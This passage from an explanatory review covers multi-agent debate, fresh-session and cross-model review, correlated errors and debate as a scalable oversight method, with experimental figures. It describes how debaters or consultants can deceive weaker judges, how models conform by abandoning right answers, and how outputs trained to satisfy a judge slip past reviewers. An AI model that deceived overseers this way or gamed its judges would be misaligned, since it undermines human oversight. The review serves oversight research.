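Models can also have a lively debate without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 survey questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. With each reply, a model labelled how far it agreed with its peer's message and gave its current answer. Qian told the models to be friendly or hostile, or gave no instruction about tone.

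Tone had a large effect on how much agreement the models reported, but their answers hardly changed. Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. In two-model debates, they switched options in about 5% of turns, and across all groups the last answer matched the first in at least 92% of comparisons.

For two of the models, Qian could also read the probability they assigned to each option. The probability of the option the model already held rose between turns, from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. Qwen did hold its reasons less strongly when both sides were disagreeing, rating its earlier written position 5.8 out of 7 after reading the peer's argument, compared with 6.7 after neutral filler. Inkling's rating barely changed.

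Qian then secretly told one model to oppose its peer's main conclusion. The share of the peer's replies expressing qualified disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the peer changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

Survey questions have no right answers, so nobody can count changes from right to wrong here, and keeping an opinion isn't necessarily stubborn. The models also agreed with most of what their peers wrote even without a friendly prompt, so they had fewer chances to conform than the GPT-4o copies did on disputed questions. But the results are a reason not to judge a debate by how much the models argue, because a developer can prompt models to object more without making them reconsider more.

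### Slowing the convergence

Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, found that models' proposals converged quickly in a simulated investing debate. Four models with different specialist roles first proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of a portfolio in cash. After five rounds, they all proposed between 55% and 61%, more than any had proposed at the start. Most of the convergence happened at the first revision. The debate covered only two market scenarios.

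In a larger test with 35 scenarios and two models, the researchers stepped in when the proposals became too similar, and let each model change at most 10% of its portfolio. This raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14. The benefit largely disappeared when they added a third model.

Another proposed remedy is to hide who gave which answer, so that a model can't favour an answer because it is its own or defer to one because it came from a peer. Hao and colleagues list anonymisation among the existing remedies for conformity and cite *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), another paper by Choi, Zhu and Li.

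Hiding who wrote each answer can remove only the conformity that depends on identity, because a model can still see when four out of five answers are the same. The copies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested converged even though the prompt identified peers only by number. The prompt did mark each copy's own previous answer, so complete anonymity might have made some difference.

Reducing conformity doesn't always improve accuracy. Hao and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged independence on the fifth of cases where a copy seemed most likely to follow its peers. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1 because the prompt made copies ignore good answers as well as bad ones. Accuracy didn't measurably improve.

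### When exchange does correct errors

A copy can adopt a right answer only if a peer has given one. Among GPT-4o copies that started wrong and didn't change their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues took 250 such cases and themselves set the four peers' answers.

| Peers with the right answer | GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards |
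|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

Here GPT-4o saw only its peers' positions, and its answer depended mostly on how many peers held each one. When only one copy had the right answer, reading the peers' reasoning didn't help it keep that answer. In 98 cases from the main experiment, a copy was right and had kept its answer when alone, but no peer shared that answer. The copy adopted a peer's wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing positions and 96% of the time after also reading the reasoning. Oversight most needs discussion to work in such cases, because a vote will miss the right answer too.

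Still, the copies' revisions did not depend only on how many peers gave each answer. Hao and colleagues compared copies whose first answers had equal support, leaving out wrong copies with no right peer to follow. After seeing their peers' positions, 33% of the wrong copies moved to the right answer, and 24% of the right copies moved to a wrong one. When they saw reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. Exchange therefore tended to favour the right answer when at least one copy had given it, but not strongly enough to make the group's vote better than when each copy reconsidered alone.

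A reliable way to check answers could help much more. In one variant of debate, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze each copy's answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. Some of that gain is luck, because copies with wrong answers kept getting new chances to guess. When the researchers used the previous round's majority instead of the answer key, accuracy was 75.2%, better than ordinary debate but below the vote. In programming, tests can serve as a partial answer key.

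Differences between the models may also help. Choi and colleagues assigned roles to copies of Qwen, which changed how the copies approached a question but gave them no new knowledge. On medical questions, with the roles of doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. But on grade-school mathematics, with a different set of roles, debate scored 80.3% and voting scored 93.7%.

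In Qian's debates, one model changed its answer after a peer explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it had not considered. Qian suggests giving models different information or tools so that they can raise more points their peers have missed, but hasn't tested the idea. For example, a model that has run the booking function with a request for 9 to 12 can report a double booking to models that have only read the code. Five copies that have all read the same code may have little to tell one another.

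## Does an independent second opinion catch more errors?

Cold reviews rely on the fact that a reviewer can't copy an answer or defer to a verdict it hasn't seen. Not seeing them is one of several kinds of independence, and each kind guards against a different problem.

| Form of independence | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the answer | Adopting the proposer's assumptions or defending earlier choices | The same model may have the same blind spots in any session |
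| The reviewer sees no earlier reviews | Anchoring on a previous score or list of faults | The answer itself can still act as an anchor |
| The reviewer is a different model | Favouring answers that resemble its own | Both models may make the same mistake |
| The reviewer gives its own answer before seeing the first | Anchoring on the proposer's answer | The reviewer's own answer may be wrong |

A review can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a different model that reads the whole conversation is still exposed to the proposer's assumptions.

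### The same model in a fresh session

The simplest cold review is to paste the answer into a new conversation and ask the same model to check it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one program for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

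| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Original session, single review | 25.7% | 28.6% | left out | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Original session, repeated review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session did significantly better than a repeated review in the original session (p = 0.004), which supports starting a new session for a second review. It also scored 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original session, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

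Even the clearer result may partly reflect the instructions. According to the prompts Song later published, the model was supposed to focus its repeated review on parts it hadn't mentioned before. If it did, it would leave out errors it had already reported, which could lower its score without making it a worse reviewer.

The first version of the paper made stronger claims. It tested only run 1 for significance and said the fresh session ranked first in all three runs, when it did so only in run 1. While correcting this, Song found that 92% of the fault descriptions in one run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not be genuine model output. With it included, the fresh session's lead over a single self-review would have been significant (p = 0.043).

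The remaining runs are uncertain too. The session that managed the experiment transcribed the reviews into files and kept no raw output, so Song describes these records as unverified rather than clean. The model also reviewed in English in fresh sessions but in Korean in the original ones. This difference could have favored either group, because the model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared its findings with Korean keywords, which would count against English reviews.

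### Errors in the model's own voice

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave good reason to expect a larger benefit from a fresh session. It presented the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or as the start of the model's own reply. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have the knowledge to correct it.

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is attributed to the user, but only 28% of the time when the same error is attributed to the model itself. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

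Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which rarely shows writers making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models trained to reason at length, which often write such words unprompted, had little or no blind spot. The average blind spot therefore probably overstates the problem for current reasoning models.

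It also provides little evidence of how many real mistakes a fresh session would expose. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that makes a mistake often lacks the knowledge to recognise it, whoever appears to have written it.

Song planted the errors, as Tsui did in most cases, yet the fresh session did only slightly better. This may be because Tsui's models continued writing after the error, whereas Song asked for a review in both sessions. An explicit request to look for faults may have much the same effect as "Wait".

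### Favouring familiar answers

A fresh session hides the proposer's conversation from the reviewer but doesn't change what the reviewer finds plausible. A model may therefore favour its own work even without being told who wrote it, a bias called self-preference. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models for this bias on nine tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. The reviewer saw the problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct.

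Lu and colleagues measured a reviewer's usefulness by imagining that the proposer tried again until the reviewer accepted an answer. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the proposer's accuracy without a reviewer. The useful critic in the earlier example approved 72 answers, 63 of them right, and the proposer's accuracy was 70%. The critic's gain would be 87.5% − 70%, or 17.5 percentage points.

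The gain was largest when the proposer and reviewer came from different model families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. In general, the more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. The reviewers never saw the proposer's conversation, so a fresh session would not have removed this bias.

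Some of the difference in gain may simply reflect how accurate the proposer already is. A proposer that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so a strong model has less room to help when it checks itself than when it checks a weaker model. Reasoning models also check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

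Reviewers helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving one.

### Adding a different model

In October 2026, Song reused the 30 pieces of work to test outside reviewers. The study covered 900 sessions, including the earlier reviews by Opus 4.6 and new ones by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any single reviewer, at 32.3%, but not significantly above the 28.6% for Opus in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside models, scored 24.0%.

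Pairs of reviews differed more. A fresh Opus review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Opus review added 8, for a total of 64 (42.7%), while a GPT-5.4 review in its place added 29, for a total of 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22.

However, GPT-5.4 also found more errors by itself, so the improvement could come from having a better reviewer, and the mixed pair should be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which all sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference could be chance (p = 0.184), so the study can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a stronger one.

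The headline figures also use the best of the three fresh Opus runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30% to 43%.

Some evidence suggests that the models notice different errors. Two fresh Opus sessions had an average overlap of 52%, meaning both found 52% of the errors that either found. The overlap was 46% between Opus and GPT-5.4, and 60% between fresh and original Opus sessions. Changing the model may therefore affect which errors a review finds more than changing the session does. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so these figures are only suggestive.

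The errors that different models found still overlapped more than they would have by chance. In the headline pair, Opus found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. If they had found errors independently, together they would have found about 64%, or 96 errors, instead of 85. Some errors were probably hard for both. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only two errors.

The best reviewer may depend on the type of work. On the tutorials, all six set-ups with outside models scored higher than all four with Opus, but on code the fresh Opus session scored highest. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Some of the outside models' false objections came from gaps in their own knowledge. A keyword search found 187 of these among their 1,995 false objections, mostly claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

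### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 20% × 20% = 4% of the questions. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 10%. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but errors that can't be found by comparing their answers are two and a half times as common in the second.

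| Overlap between mistakes | Both right | Models disagree | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| Half shared | 70% | 20% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

As the overlap grows, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A reviewer that copies the other model's answer has a similar effect, but overlap can weaken the evidence even if neither model sees the other's answer.

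When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and their disagreement reveals an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among another 349 models, mostly answering ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In the example with half-shared mistakes, a rate of 60% would mean that both models give the same wrong answer to 6% of the questions.

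In both these collections, models from the same company shared more mistakes than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies, which is a reason to doubt that better models will make better independent reviewers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this pattern, because two good models would both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong.

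An attractive wrong option can mislead many models at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

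Different families don't necessarily solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of questions on which both models are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example with half-shared mistakes, both error rates are 0.2 and ρ is 0.375. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce the shared errors from 10% to about 8%. Leaving ρ unchanged but halving the second model's error rate would reduce them to 6.5%, so a more accurate reviewer can be worth more than a more different one.

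Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more by testing the pair itself than by checking which companies made the models.

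This is less encouraging than the results of Lu and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Lu's reviewers judged solutions written by models, so using a reviewer from another family could avoid a model's bias towards its own style of reasoning. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, neither model had written the claims. A reviewer from another family may therefore reduce self-preference but still share many of the proposer's factual mistakes.

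Developers can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they have both accepted a false claim. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

Training can also produce errors that many reviewers accept. Zhou trained a model to satisfy its own judgements on grade-school mathematics, then showed its wrong answers to a panel of three models from different families. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models approved it, yet it still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

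### What a cold reviewer needs to know

Hiding the conversation can also hide the requirements, such as whether a booking program should allow back-to-back meetings.

Song's results show no clear harm from withholding the request. Withholding it changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini Pro and +3.0 for Gemini Flash, although the last gain shrinks to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. Among the fresh Opus sessions, the one without the request scored 4.8 points higher, a difference that narrowly missed significance. But many of the planted errors, such as contradictions and false facts, were visible in the work itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that is internally sound but doesn't do what the user asked.

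A cold reviewer can see the requirements without seeing the proposer's reasoning or anyone's verdict. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, a separate model checks each result. It receives only the claim and the full text of the earlier results that the claim relies on. The model restates the claim in its own words, checks whether the earlier results support it, and tries to derive it another way or test it on special cases.

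The proposer lists the results its claim relies on, but it could leave out an implicit assumption. The system therefore adds a final reviewer that checks the problem, every recorded step and the proposed answer. This reviewer sees more of the proposer's work, so it can more easily find a gap in the reasoning, but it can also more easily adopt the proposer's framing.

### Answering before comparing

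A reviewer that can solve a problem alone may still do worse after reading someone else's answer. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), two models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed another model's draft answers, 786 of which were right.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
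| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

When Haiku reviewed a draft, it got 41 fewer answers right than when it worked alone, and 24 fewer than the draft it was meant to improve. Its accuracy when working alone did not predict this. The review also used a different prompt, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the draft.

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the stronger of two models gave the same final answer as the other on 57.7% of questions when it reviewed the other's answers, compared with 41.8% when it worked alone. Some of that increase would be sensible correction, but the reviewers also gave up right answers, usually for the answer they had been shown. In a control, reviewers saw their own earlier answer instead and tended to keep it, so reviewing itself doesn't explain most of the lost right answers.

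The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer answer first and compare afterwards. Few experiments test this directly. The strongest result is still Zhou's, in which committing to an answer first almost stopped reviewers from accepting wrong answers.

Zhou also explains why committing first works. If a judge solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its rate of wrong acceptances therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. When the judge was prompted to recompute the answer while looking at the proposer's, the rate was ten times that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently. Hiding the proposer's answer altogether gave a rate of about 1%, no better than committing first, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

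These wrong answers came from a model trained to satisfy the judge, so they were probably harder to reject than ordinary mistakes. Answering first also requires a capable judge. On programming problems, it helped the larger models but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Suppose a judge answers each problem before seeing the proposer's answer, then accepts the proposer's answer only if the two match. If the judge solves 60% of the problems, whether or not the proposer gets them right, it will reject 40% of the proposer's right answers. If the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge will also accept 24% of the proposer's wrong answers. Answering first protects the judge from anchoring, but a weak judge can't supervise a much stronger model just by comparing answers.

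In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found both outcomes in one experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly wrote programs. Each program's score depended on visible tests and Claude Opus 4.8's verdict, and the scores determined which programs to develop further. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. The table shows how many faulty programs received high scores, out of 96 in each run.

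| Task | Judge sees the program first | Judge writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging time intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the programs were supposed to merge intervals that overlap or touch, but many also joined 1–2 to 3–4, which do neither. Opus noticed this and gave it as a reason for full marks. Once Opus had committed to a correct solution of its own, the faulty programs no longer scored well. On the second task, Opus's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so comparing programs with it rewarded the same mistake.

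Even the success on intervals may have depended on luck. When Gozel asked Opus to solve that task three more times, it succeeded only once, and the result could have been reversed if Opus had committed to a wrong solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task all three times and wrongly accepted only four faulty programs, even when it saw them first. Testing whether a judge can do the task takes little effort, and here it was a better guide to the judge's performance than general ability.

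In practice, judges still rarely answer first. Gozel examined 24 standard judge set-ups from eight software frameworks and found that none required the judge to do this. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the proposer's answer visible, much like the prompt that failed in Zhou's experiment.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats a judge without a reference answer as implicitly solving the task again, except when a small check is enough, such as verifying units or testing a boundary case. Trying the booking from 9 to 12 is a check of this kind.

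When the two answers differ, the mismatch alone doesn't show which is wrong. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, a solver sees only the problem statement, and a joint review then compares its attempt with the reference solution. A mismatch leads to an investigation, since the solver may have made a mistake, the reference may be faulty, or the wording may be ambiguous. If the reviewers change the problem statement, a solver attempts the new version without seeing the reference.

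## Does assigning sides improve the criticism?

When two answers differ, a developer can have models argue for them before a judge to find out which is wrong. Each model can defend the answer it would give on its own, or the developer can assign the sides.

Assigning sides ensures that one model looks for faults. If two models had both accepted the faulty booking function, they would report that it works, and the judge would see no objection. A model assigned to attack the function gains nothing by agreeing, so it has a reason to keep trying unusual bookings until it reaches the 9 to 12 booking that exposes the fault. Assigning sides also guards against sycophancy, because a debater that gives in loses.

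The drawback of assigning sides is that the attacker objects to every answer, right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from an objection until it examines the content. This hardly matters if the judge can check the objection, for example by running the booking from 9 to 12. A judge that can't check the content can only compare two arguments, each written to support an assigned side.

Human groups may face a similar trade-off. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more and better ideas than people told to play devil's advocate. The comparison with AI models is loose, because generating ideas is a different task from judging an answer.

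### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In all the early language experiments where debate succeeded, the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories averaging 28,000 characters in length. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

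When people argued, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

Debate helped by giving each debater an opponent who could quote whatever they left out, not by showing the judge more of the story. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average, and human consultants 5.8%. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Wrong verdicts after debate had other causes, some of them avoidable. In 46% of these verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round.

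*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate between language models improved judges' accuracy on the same collection of questions. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by generating several speeches and keeping the most convincing one. AI judges then reached 76% accuracy, compared with 54% without debate, according to Quanta Magazine. A judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Human judges reached 88% with debate and 60% without help, according to *Debate simulation*, a developer's summary of the research.

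Greater persuasiveness raised judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, where it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

Debate works unusually well when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. The judge starts with almost no information, so any relevant quotation helps, and neither side can fake one because software marks genuine quotations. If a debater quotes a misleading sentence, the opponent can quote the next one. In a dispute about a proof or a program, the judge often has all the material but lacks the skill to assess it, and no software marks a step of reasoning as genuine. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore consider missing information a poor stand-in for missing ability.

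### When the judge has the same material

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when no text is hidden from the judge. Quanta Magazine and Michael described this Google DeepMind study very differently. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models took turns as judge.

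Debate scored higher than consultancy on every type of task. The table compares debate with a stricter baseline, in which the judge answers alone without the article. The last column covers the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden.

| Judge | Debate when an article is hidden | Debate when nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
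| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The two middle judges are the most informative for oversight because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. They gained little or nothing when no text was hidden.

Even on the tasks with an article, every judge did best by reading it directly. Debating a text is useful only when the judge can't read all of it, as with a very large body of documents.

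The number of rounds made no significant difference either. If rebuttals were exposing errors, three rounds should have helped judges more than one. Hiding a text doesn't guarantee success, since there was also no significant benefit in two earlier experiments that used the same collection of stories and had people make only one or two speeches each.

Carro and colleagues provide newer evidence from assigned-side debates with no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies, such as mirror life, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50%. Many began with a false belief, and debate raised the group's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging but only somewhat above chance. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

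AI judges that already knew more gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also covers where debate stops helping.

### A consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time

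Most of these comparisons set debate against a consultant who is randomly assigned an answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that this baseline is too weak, because nobody would choose to consult an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Roger proposed that debate should instead have to beat open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which answer the human consultant defended. The judge was right 60% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that the judge was right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer.

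Now suppose the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is right 90% of the time, but judges react to its arguments as before. In the debate, one side defends the same answer, and the judge is right 84% of the time whichever side is correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

| Judge's method | Right answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Judge's accuracy | Youden's J |
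|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| Open consultancy | 792 | 40 | 85.2% | 0.48 |
| Debate | 756 | 16 | 84% | 0.68 |

When the consultant chooses which side to argue, consultancy is slightly more accurate than debate, and a judge who checks nothing is the most accurate. Debate still catches the most wrong answers, but also rejects more right ones. Letting the consultant choose makes the test more realistic but makes accuracy a worse measure of oversight.

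A researcher involved in the debate experiments made a similar point in reply to Roger. They also defended random assignment because it starts both methods at 50%, so any improvement has to come from the arguments. They also said that the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate, in which a debater chooses its answer too.

Besides a better baseline, Roger proposes that developers train the consultant to choose the answer it could defend most convincingly, then use its choice without a judge. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model inclined to deceive would earn the highest reward by picking them.

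Letting a consultant choose which side to argue could sometimes work better than debate. Suppose arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but chance differences in wording have a much larger effect. A judge comparing one argument for each side will then be right only a little over half the time. The consultant can't predict which wording will happen to convince the judge, so it does best by choosing the truth every time. This example assumes that seeing the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

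Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiment on persuasive debaters, rejected that assumption. A model could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who reads only one might accept either, whereas a debate makes the judge compare them. Khan also saw no reason to assume that true answers are more convincing in consultancy. If false answers are more convincing, an open consultant that wants to deceive will argue for the false answer every time, while a randomly assigned one will argue for it only half the time. Roger had acknowledged this case and answered that anyone who knew they were in it should guess instead of consulting the model, but it is hard to know that.

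### When models choose their own side

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate and found much the same trade-off as in the table above. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally well whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy was roughly equal when nothing was hidden from the judges, and open consultancy did better when an article was hidden from them.

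The models in that experiment were assigned their answers rather than choosing them, and the researchers reused transcripts in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model gave when asked directly. The opponent always had to defend the other answer, and nobody trained the consultants to be convincing, so the experiment doesn't test Roger's proposal.

When the consultant chooses which side to argue, the judge can also end up agreeing with whatever it says. In one set-up discussed in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, the judge agreed with the consultant every time. Its accuracy was 60.8% because the consultant was right that often, and its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

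In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published tests in which every debater was free to choose its side. In their two-proposer format, two models each wrote a solution to a programming or visual reasoning problem, and a weaker judge could accept both, one or neither. Judges were significantly less accurate with debate than with consultancy in six of eight comparisons, and there was no clear difference in the other two.

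The worst results came from programming problems, with GPT-5-mini proposing and GPT-5-nano judging:

| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy when both solutions were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 30% | not given |
| Solutions and separate arguments | 39% | 62% |
| Solutions and a debate | 90% | 11% |

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right. This was true in the experiments with assigned answers, because the researchers always paired a right answer with a wrong one. Those experiments therefore didn't test the case that overseers most need to notice, in which every available answer is wrong.

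Free choice of sides explains only part of the failure. Two models assigned to defend two wrong answers would probably mislead a judge in the same way, since neither would have a reason to argue that both are wrong. Assigning one model to attack a solution without defending a rival would avoid this problem. Both solutions were right in 82% of the programming rounds, so the programming result also depends on a minority of cases.

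The debates produced some real criticism that the verdicts didn't reflect. Models examining each other's programs often found that the problem itself was faulty or ambiguous, while consultants did not. Early experiments showed that 171 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions, so Elasky and Nakasako repaired the benchmark before using it. A developer might value finding such flaws more than a slightly better verdict.

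### Defending an answer the model doesn't hold

Debate with assigned sides works best if a model can make the strongest case for either side. Many models can't, and this may have made debate look better than it is.

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. The judges probably noticed its clumsy lies. Human consultants were much better at lying. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that all five debaters they compared were more persuasive when assigned the correct answer, particularly when no text was hidden. They noted that training for honesty may have handicapped the dishonest side.

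A model doesn't always believe the correct answer, however. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues that used subjective questions to separate belief from correctness, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. This helps the judge when the model's belief is true. But if both debaters are copies of a model with the same false belief, the copy assigned the correct answer will tend to argue less persuasively, and the debate will favour the false one.

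Models may also drift away from their assigned side. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues worried that debaters trained to be truthful would exploit ambiguous wording and end up making the same claim in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a broader position. For example, a debater with a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft also had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed. The rule kept the debaters in disagreement, but it made one of them defend a larger falsehood than the question required.

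Training a model to win debates could make it better at arguing for answers it would otherwise reject. The judge would then hear stronger objections, but could no longer identify the false side by its weak arguments.

### Letting debaters concede

Jiang and colleagues tried a different approach in July 2026, allowing models to change their minds. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In their method, called disagreement resolution:

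1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the specific premise or step behind the disagreement.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other model's.
3. It writes a new argument.
4. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns, and a weaker judge picks an answer.

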